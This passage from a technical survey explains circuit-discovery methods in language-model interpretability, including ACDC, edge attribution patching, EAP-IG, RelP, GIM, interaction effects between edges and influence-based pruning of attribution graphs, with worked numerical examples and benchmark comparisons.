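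*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026, measures the problem directly. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation steps, fitted a transcoder to its MLP block, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

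The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight exists because "IN" and "utions" share the residual stream with everything else, and it can only make predictions worse. In practice it has little effect because other paths outweigh it. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

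A weight's size was generally a poor guide to whether it was helpful or harmful, since both kinds occurred at every magnitude. For some features, though, the largest weights were the right ones. One feature that is active on newlines seemed, from its weights, to depend mainly on the position in the text, but the position signal arrived along two routes that nearly cancelled out. An attribution graph for a single prompt would add up both routes, whereas someone reading the weights has to notice the second one.

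Effectiveness is better for finding weights to discard than for separating helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but some were harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10%, and still left about 50 million weights to read, 17 times the number of parameters in the original one-layer model.

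## Scoring each connection by intervention or gradient

Fixed weights are a poor guide to which connections matter, so most circuit researchers patch each edge while the model runs on real prompts and record how the metric changes:

effect of an edge = metric with that edge patched − metric on the clean run

If the metric is the logit difference, an effect of −1 means patching the edge reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by one unit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same definition with the opposite sign. The measurement is exact for a single edge but requires a separate run of the model for every edge.

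### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, turns these measurements into a search. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, so it reaches a node only after all the nodes that read from it. At each node it does the following for every incoming edge:

1. Patch the edge with its corrupted value, together with all the edges already removed.
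2. Measure how much further this takes the predictions from those of the full model.
3. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand.

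ACDC tests each edge in a partly pruned model, so the order of the tests can change the result. In a small two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they tested the heads in ascending rather than descending order. The metric matters even more. They measured how well ACDC separated edges in the hand-found circuits from other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.87 on indirect-object sentences and 0.85 on the greater-than task with KL divergence, but only 0.59 and 0.46 with each task's own metric.

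One problem with the logit difference is that removing edges can raise it. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, both above and below the full model's value. A search that rewards a high logit difference also discards heads that make the right answer less likely, such as 10.7 and 11.10, even though they contribute to the model's behavior. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

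ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges, or roughly the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) overstate this growth as exponential in the number of nodes in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, but ACDC still needs too many runs for large models. At one test per second, the 1.6 million edges of Llama-3.1 8B would take more than 18 days. The tests have to run in sequence because each depends on earlier decisions, and a different threshold requires a new search.

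### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Suppose node u sends the vector z to node v on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Patching the edge adds z′ − z to v's input. If the change is small, the metric changes by approximately the size of the step times the slope, which is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

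EAP score of u → v = (z′ − z) · g

where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input, calculated on the clean prompt.

The method takes little compute because v's input is a sum. Changing any term slightly has the same effect as changing the total by the same amount, so every edge into v uses the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that write to the stream and, with queries, keys and values counted separately, 445 inputs that read from it. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the 157 differences, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the 445 gradients. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is then the dot product of a difference and a gradient. A larger model makes each pass slower and adds dot products, but the method still needs only three passes for each pair of prompts.

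As a small example, let the signals have two dimensions. A head sends (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, so the difference is (−1.5, 0.5). If the gradient at the reader's input is (0.8, −0.4), then

score = (−1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −1.4

EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would reduce the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.1. If another head's signal to the same reader changes by (0.4, 0.8), that edge's score is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, because the change is in a direction that doesn't affect the metric.

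Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks they tested. This was surprising because EAP is a rather poor approximation of the interventions that ACDC performs exactly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and overstated the effects by about a factor of two. But a method can rank edges well without estimating their effects well, as long as the important edges stand out. On indirect-object sentences, only six edges outside the known circuit had a score beyond ±0.25. The researchers recommend using EAP to remove most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

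EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### Averaging over blended prompts

The same thing can happen with other metrics when the slope at the clean prompt is unrepresentative. Suppose the metric rises from 0 to 1 as a signal a goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

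EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, then

EAP-IG score of u → v = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × the sum of g(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)) for k = 1, …, m

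Each g is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts. One blend might have an embedding halfway between "John" and "Sally", which corresponds to no actual word. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, ending with the clean prompt. This takes five forward and backward passes where EAP takes one, so it is about five times slower, regardless of the number of edges. In the example above, if the signal moves evenly from 0 to 3, the five points are at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. With more steps, the score would approach the true effect of −1.

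Most blends produce predictions that differ from the clean run's, so EAP-IG can use KL divergence. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that help the right answer from changes that hurt it, and that EAP-IG with this metric can miss important components that work against the right answer.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. On the task of completing prompts like "Tirana, the capital of", the gap in faithfulness was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, although the task depends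 on it. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges, and after the researchers removed these dead ends, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

Exact patching still did better on indirect-object sentences, where its circuits quickly passed 0.8 while both gradient methods, when using the logit difference, levelled off at about 0.6. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true patching effects on all six tasks, higher than EAP's. EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the true one, but EAP-IG did better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

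### Overlap with a known circuit

In 2023, researchers judged these methods mainly by whether they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 that this test could be misleading, because the circuits EAP found shared many nodes with the known ones but were sometimes unfaithful.

They then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Overlap predicted faithfulness well on average, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes, largely because circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was a much less reliable predictor. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals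 circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped. Which edges two circuits share also matters, because losing one essential edge can reduce faithfulness more than losing dozens of minor ones.

Circuits found by hand are also imperfect standards. Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits they used probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. Later benchmarks on ordinary language models have therefore scored faithfulness directly.

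### Correcting the gradient

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the errors come from when gradients estimate the effect of patching a component. If δ is the change in the component's signal and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric (the Hessian), then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

The second term measures how much the slope changes along the way. In the example above, a second term of +0.5 would change the estimate from −1.4 to −0.9.

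Earlier fixes corrected for this curvature inside the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of it arises downstream of that component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting MLP neurons using only their local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

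Their own correction calculates the second-order term directly, which requires an extra backward pass for each component. To save time, they first calculate the ratio of this term to the original estimate and correct only the components where the ratio is large. A version that splits the correction into five steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1 8B by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have needed about 25 GPU-days per task for a model of that size, because here it has to do the averaging separately for each component.

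RelP, or relevance patching, keeps EAP's cost of two forward passes and one backward pass but changes the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, set out to correct the noisy gradients of deep, strongly nonlinear networks. They multiply the change in a component's output by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the parts that produced it. The rules they used were these:

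- At a normalisation step, treat the divisor as a constant.
- At an activation function of the form x × Φ(x), treat Φ(x) as a constant, so that the slope is Φ(x).
- Where an MLP block multiplies two signals that both depend on its input, give each half the credit.
- At a linear step, use the ordinary gradient.

The rule for activation functions helps where an ordinary gradient vanishes. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has zero slope near x = −0.75. If patching changes x from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by about 2.1, but the ordinary gradient predicts no change. RelP instead uses Φ(−0.75), about 0.23, and predicts a rise of about 0.6, which is still too low but keeps the neuron from looking irrelevant.

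The table compares both methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. It gives each method's correlation with the true effects for some of the models tested.

| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
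| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP's gains for MLP blocks in the GPT-2 models are very large. Its estimates were much less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, than in the smaller ones. One model is not enough to establish a trend, but the near-perfect results on GPT-2 don't carry over to every larger model. RelP also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

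Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address a different fault, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold the value 1, and ignores a third that holds 0. Its output is 1. If an ablation removes the attention score for one of the first two positions, softmax moves the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Only removing both scores changes it. The gradient has the same blind spot. If s is the attention weight at each position and h is how strongly the output depends on that weight, then

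gradient for the score at position j = sⱼ × the sum, over the other positions k, of sₖ × (hⱼ − hₖ)

When the positions with large weights have equal h, only the terms with tiny weights are left, so the gradient almost vanishes. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), recalculates the softmax during the backward pass with a temperature of 2. This spreads the weights more evenly, so positions with different values contribute more to the gradient. GIM also makes two changes that resemble RelP's rules: it treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, including queries and keys. For example, suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the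 input, and the key is 5 times the input. The product of the query and key is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 on the score where higher is better, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods did about the same on the other main score. The first score takes into account whether an edge helps or hurts, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. The softmax change may not account for much of the gain. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn on a related task, scoring the words of the input. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69, which fell to 0.36 without the normalisation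 rule, 0.45 without the halving and 0.68 without the softmax change. The softmax change also assumes that a perturbation affects all the interacting attention scores together, which they admit may not hold.

These methods can disagree about which components matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks in five models. The two methods' rankings of heads and MLP blocks had an average correlation of 0.36. Changing the scoring method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

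### Why separate scores can fail

An edge's importance can depend on which other edges are present, a more basic problem that better gradients don't solve. Three small functions show this. Let x and y represent two edges into the same node, each equal to 1 if the edge is intact and 0 if it is patched, and let m be the node's output.

- OR gate: m = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Either edge is enough.
- AND gate: m = xy. Both edges are necessary.
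- ADDER gate: m = (x + y)/2. Each edge contributes half.

With both edges intact, m is 1 in all three cases, and with both patched it is 0. The scores for the individual edges are very different:

| Gate | Patch x only | Patch y only | Patch both | EAP score of each | Averaged score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| ADDER | −½ | −½ | −1 | −½ | −½ |

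For the OR gate, patching either edge alone doesn't change the output because the other edge is enough to produce it. The gradient for x is 1 − y, which is zero when y is 1, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. A method that discards low-scoring edges would remove both and lose the output. For the AND gate, patching either edge alone removes the entire output, so the separate effects add up to twice the effect of patching both.

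The last column averages the gradient while x and y move together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, the gradient is 1 − t for the OR gate and t for the AND gate, so both average one half. The scores add up to the joint effect. EAP-IG is similar because blending the prompts changes all the signals together. Its usual five steps would give −0.4 for each OR edge and −0.6 for each AND edge, since they include the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end.

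But averaging gives all three gates the same scores, although they need different treatment. If a circuit can include only one of the two edges, the OR gate still outputs 1, the ADDER outputs ½ and the AND gate outputs 0.

ACDC partly avoids the problem because it tests edges in sequence. Once it has removed the first OR edge, removing the second would damage the output, so it keeps the second. The circuit still works, but it contains only one of the two routes, and the order of the tests determines which. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with a built-in OR gate, where ACDC found one input and a gradient-based method found neither.

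### Measuring the interaction between two edges

Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the part of their joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching the first − effect of patching the second

This is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER. The definition works for any pair of edges. Where two edges enter the same input of a node, Tan and colleagues also derive a formula. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes that patching makes to the two signals, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input on the clean prompt, then

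interaction ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

Both changes are −1, so the interaction equals the mixed second derivative, which is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. The formula is exact here because these derivatives are constant. In a real network, they vary as the signals change, and the exact interaction uses their average over all combinations of partial patches to the two edges. The short formula assumes that the changes are small and the metric is smooth, so it can fail for large changes or at the kink in a ReLU.

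EAP leaves this term out because it uses only first derivatives. EAP-IG can include some of the term's effect, but it spreads that effect over individual edge scores, which don't show which edges interact. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curvature for each component on its own but not the cross-terms between components, which would take computation proportional to the square of the number of components.

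### Starting from the corrupted prompt

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found a way to tell the gates apart without testing every pair. Most circuit methods start with the clean run and patch in corrupted signals, which Chen and colleagues call noising. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores clean signals. Restoring either edge of an OR gate brings back the whole output, so both edges now look important. Restoring only one edge of an AND gate has no effect on the output.

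Noising therefore recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates. ACDC and methods that learn which edges to keep also find some of the remaining edges, but first-order gradient estimates find none. The researchers run one search with noising and one with denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. This requires a second search, but the compute needed doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

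The analysis also explains how a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness score for attribution graphs. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. In the language models they studied, OR gates usually joined backup routes for the same function, and AND gates joined routes for different functions that the task required. A search that aims only for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to drop backup routes.

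Real interactions are often less clear-cut. If m = x + y − ½xy, for example, either edge alone gives 1 but both together give 1.5, which is between an OR gate and an ADDER. Chen and colleagues' proofs also assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. The classification also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps too many edges compared with the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. The researchers check for this with a misalignment score.

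## Ranking components by paths, flow and influence

The weight of an edge in an attribution graph is the direct effect of one node on the next. Most features also act through other features, so a single weight doesn't show how much a node matters to the output. Patching avoids this problem because it measures the change at the output. With an attribution graph, researchers have to combine the weights along every path from a node to the output.

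A graph with five nodes is enough to compare ways of ranking components. The source s connects to a and b with weight 1 each. Node c receives 0.9 from a and 0.1 from b, and the output t receives 0.7 from c and 0.3 from b. Three paths lead from s to t: s→a→c→t, s→b→c→t and s→b→t.

### Summing over all paths

Ameisen and colleagues store the edge weights in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. They take absolute values and scale each row to add up to 1, as with the replacement score. For example, if node c received 1.8 from a and 0.2 from b, the shares become 0.9 and 0.1. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all its paths to the output, where a path's strength is again the product of its shares.

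The entries of A give the strength of every one-edge path, those of A² give the two-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the influences on t are:

| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| a | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
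| b | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.37 |

The series stops because the graph has no cycles. A path can't visit the same node twice, so in a graph of n nodes no path has more than n − 1 edges. Here A⁴ is already zero. *SCAN* (2026), which uses the same series to choose which parts of a model to edit, gives the closed form for matrices whose norm is below 1. Only a graph with cycles needs such a condition, so the formula still holds for Ameisen and colleagues' matrix, whose rows sum to exactly 1.

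A model usually has several likely next tokens, so the method sums a node's influence on each of them, weighted by the token's probability. The published pseudocode needs B transposed before this step. As printed, the multiplication follows paths that start at the output tokens, and no such paths exist, so every node would score zero.

### Katz centrality and PageRank

In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz proposed ranking people in a social network by counting the chains of connections that lead to them, giving longer chains less weight. Katz centrality uses the same series with αA in place of A, where α is the discount for each step. Chains in a social network can loop, so the sum is infinite unless α is small enough. An attribution graph has no loops, so α can be 1. Influence also differs from Katz centrality in counting only the paths that end at the output, whereas Katz counted chains from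 every member of the network.

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, adds the normalisation. It models a reader who clicks on random links, and ranks pages by how often the reader visits them. Influence also describes a random walk, which starts at the output and steps backwards, moving to each input of the current node with a probability equal to that input's share. The influence of a node is the probability that the walk passes through it. From t, the walk goes to c 70% of the time, and from c it goes to a 90% of the time, so it passes through a 63% of the time. The walk ends at an input token or an error node, and the replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token.

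A reader who only followed links on the web could get stuck on one page or circle among a few forever. PageRank therefore adds occasional jumps to random pages, at a rate someone has to choose. The backward walk in an attribution graph always ends, so it needs no jumps.

### Pruning by influence

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to about 80% of the summed influence of all nodes. They then score each edge between the remaining nodes:

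edge score = normalised weight × influence of the node the edge enters

For an edge into an output token, the token's probability replaces the influence. The method keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. If edges were spread evenly, removing 90% of the nodes would leave 1% of the edges, and the edge step would then remove roughly four fifths of those.

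Pruning to 80% of the influence can keep a different share of what reaches the output. The influences of a, b and c add up to 1.70, and c and a account for 78% of this. Adding b would go over 80%, so the rule drops b. This leaves only the path through a and c, which has a strength of 0.63. The 78% and the 0.63 differ because the total influence counts a path through two nodes twice, once for each node. Ameisen and colleagues describe the percentages as a very rough guide to how much influence pruning loses.

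They also call the thresholds arbitrary, having chosen them by hand to keep the graphs readable. As a partial check, *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with many pairs of thresholds and scores each edge by the fraction of runs in which it survives. An edge that survives every run doesn't depend on the exact cutoff, but it may still depend on the decision to rank by influence.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead prunes each pair of layers separately, using absolute edge weights. This avoids comparing weights across layers with different scales. But a purely local rule ranks the edges from s to a and from s to b equally because both have weight 1, even though their scores in the whole graph are 0.63 and 0.37. Local pruning can also leave fragments with no connection to the output, so the method needs a further step to extract a connected graph.

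Influence can also guide the construction of a graph that is too large to compute in full. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. One image has over a thousand positions, so computing the inputs of every active feature at every position was infeasible. The method started from one target feature and repeatedly computed the inputs of the features found so far that seemed to influence the target most, using up to 1,000 backward passes. Each graph took about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU.

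They then merged the copies of each feature at different positions and pruned with the same 80% and 98% thresholds. This reduced the nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the edges by a factor of 10, far less than in Anthropic's graphs, probably in part because the search had already left out many weak features and the method never prunes error nodes. The same thresholds can produce very different reductions, depending on how researchers built the graph.

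### Maximum flow

Another approach treats each edge's weight as its capacity, the most flow it can carry. Flow that enters a middle node must also leave it, and the maximum flow is the largest amount that can get from s to t. In the example it is 1, because the two edges into t can carry 0.7 and 0.3. These two edges are also the minimum cut, the set of edges with the lowest total capacity whose removal separates s from t. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the minimum cut. With normalised weights, neither number is informative, because the weights into the output always add up to 1.

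The flow through each node would be more useful, but the maximum flow doesn't determine it. The pipe from c to t must carry its full 0.7, but c can receive all of that from a, or 0.6 from a and 0.1 from b. The flow through a can therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, so a ties with c at 0.7 and ranks below it otherwise.

Influence is one of these maximum flows, because the edge scores used for pruning never exceed the capacities, balance at every node, and deliver a total of 1 to t. In this flow, each node's total is split among its inputs in proportion to their weights, so 0.63 passes through a.

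Attention flow, a method from 2020, ranks input tokens by maximum flow with attention weights as capacities, and it has the same ambiguity. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, set up each problem twice, the second time with all the edges reversed. They got different optimal flows for every sentence they tried. Their solution is to add a penalty for each edge,

penalty = −μ × [log f + log(u − f)]

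where f is the flow on the edge, u is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as a pipe becomes empty or full, and this leaves exactly one best solution. In the example, as μ shrinks towards zero, the flow through a settles at about 0.64.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players. The proof is narrow because they define the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of those tokens' flows in the solution for the full graph, without recomputing the flow with some tokens removed. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its own flow.

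They tested the method on text classifiers by masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. The best version, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to get the capacities, caused the largest drop on four of five datasets. On IMDB film reviews the drop was 0.498, compared with 0.371 for the best earlier method. On Yelp reviews two earlier methods did slightly better.

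The improvement may not come from the flow calculation, though. With attention weights alone as capacities, the drop on IMDB was 0.313, lower than the 0.329 for raw attention weights with no flow. The gradients seem to matter more. The flow calculation also gets slower as the text gets longer, and it ranks input tokens rather than heads or features.

### Tracing routes back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction back through the model with one forward pass and no paired prompt. In their graph, the nodes are the vectors at each token position after each block, and each node is a sum of incoming vectors. They score a vector z by how close it is to the sum y:

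proximity of z to y = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each incoming vector's proximity by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

Suppose three vectors, (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), add up to (2, 1). Their proximities to the sum are 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are two thirds, one third and zero. The third vector gets a zero share because it is too far from the sum, even though it cancels part of the first entry and supplies half of the second.

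The search starts at the final vector, keeps every incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeats this from the nodes those edges come from. In the five-node example, a threshold of 0.2 removes only the edge from b to c. The method checks one edge at a time and ignores the total strength of a path. It would keep a chain of ten edges with a share of 0.3 each, although the product of the shares is about six in a million.

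The method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. It found most of the heads in the known circuit, along with several others that were active on nearly every sentence. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. They see finding the extra heads as an advantage, because the method shows both what the prediction uses in general and what is specific to the task. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both this method and path patching, lists the generic components and larger circuits as a drawback.

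The greater-than task shows how much the choice of paired prompt can matter. Earlier researchers had used a prompt ending in "01" as the contrast, since almost any year is later. Ferrando and Voita found that the model uses the same heads on that prompt, presumably because it still has to rule out "00". When they changed the ending to "00", the heads that compare numbers became less important. Because their method needs no pair, they could also apply it to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences, and they found that some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, matter for most kinds of text.

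### Searching for whole paths

A search can also rank complete paths. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, start from one target feature, find all the one-step paths into it, and keep the N strongest. They then extend each of these backwards in every possible way, keep the N strongest of the resulting paths, and repeat.

With N = 2, the search in the example first keeps the edges from c and b to t. It then extends these to a→c→t, with strength 0.63, and s→b→t, with strength 0.30, and drops b→c→t, with strength 0.07. Node b therefore gets a score of 0.30 instead of its full 0.37. A node that acts through many weak paths can lose much more of its score, or all of it.

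If a→c→t and b→c→t both survived, merging them into a graph by adding up the scores along each path would count the 0.7 from c to t twice. Dunefsky and colleagues count each shared stretch once, so a node's score is the sum over the distinct paths that start at it. They also keep the signs of the weights and rank paths from the most positive down, so they never select a path that strongly suppresses the target.

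All these calculations assume that effects multiply along a path, which is exact only if the steps between nodes are linear. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), measure the effect of a path in the original model instead. To remove a path through nodes a, b and c, they do the following:

1. Take the output of a and set the change Δ to its negative. To replace the path's signal with its value on the corrupted prompt, set Δ to the difference between the two outputs.
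2. Add Δ to the input of b, run b again, and let the new Δ be the change in its output.
3. Do the same at c, using the change from b.
4. Add the last Δ to the final residual stream and measure the effect on the logits.

Only the nodes on the path run again, and all their other inputs keep their original values. Patching an edge, by contrast, affects every path that uses it. In the five-node example, patching the edge from s to b changes t by 0.37, while removing only the path s→b→t changes it by 0.30.

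The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Brunello and colleagues also search backwards from the logits and extend only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that extending a path never increases its effect. This can fail when two extensions have large but opposite effects, because the partial path then has almost no effect and the search drops both extensions.

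On the indirect-object task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. For Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, each edge's score was the sum of the scores of all paths containing it. The table gives the distance between the resulting circuits and the full model, where 0 is best.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
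|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| A version of EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Path search, signal removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Path search, corrupted signal | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Path search with corrupted signals matches exact edge patching on GPT-2 small but does little better than random scores on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues think it finds too few edges there because it keeps scoring the same edges on different paths. A lower threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Information flow routes do poorly on both models, although the benchmark puts them at a disadvantage because it tests how well a circuit distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, and the method never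 uses the corrupted prompt.

### Rankings from attention weights

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) applies PageRank directly to the attention weights of a single head. The weights at each position add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk between tokens. The walk also makes occasional random jumps, as in PageRank, and a token's rank is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. A token therefore ranks higher if it receives attention from other important tokens.

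They tested the ranking on image classifiers by masking the top tokens and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. For the DINOv2 family, the ranking scored 0.64, compared with 0.71 for adding up the attention each token receives. For three other families, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.03.

The walk applies the same attention matrix repeatedly, whereas the model applies it once and then moves on to the next layer. The method is also a poor fit for models like GPT-2, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Without the random jumps, the walk would always end up at the first token and stay there.

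In *Attention as a Routing Graph* (September 2026), Manvi and Tajreen keep all heads and layers separate. Each edge is one head at one layer attending from one position to another. Its score is the attention weight times the length of the value vector, a rough measure of how much the head passes along that edge. Starting at the last token, they keep the 15 strongest incoming edges, then move back to the tokens those edges came from and repeat, for a total of four steps. This takes one forward pass, compared with 145 for patching every head in GPT-2 small.

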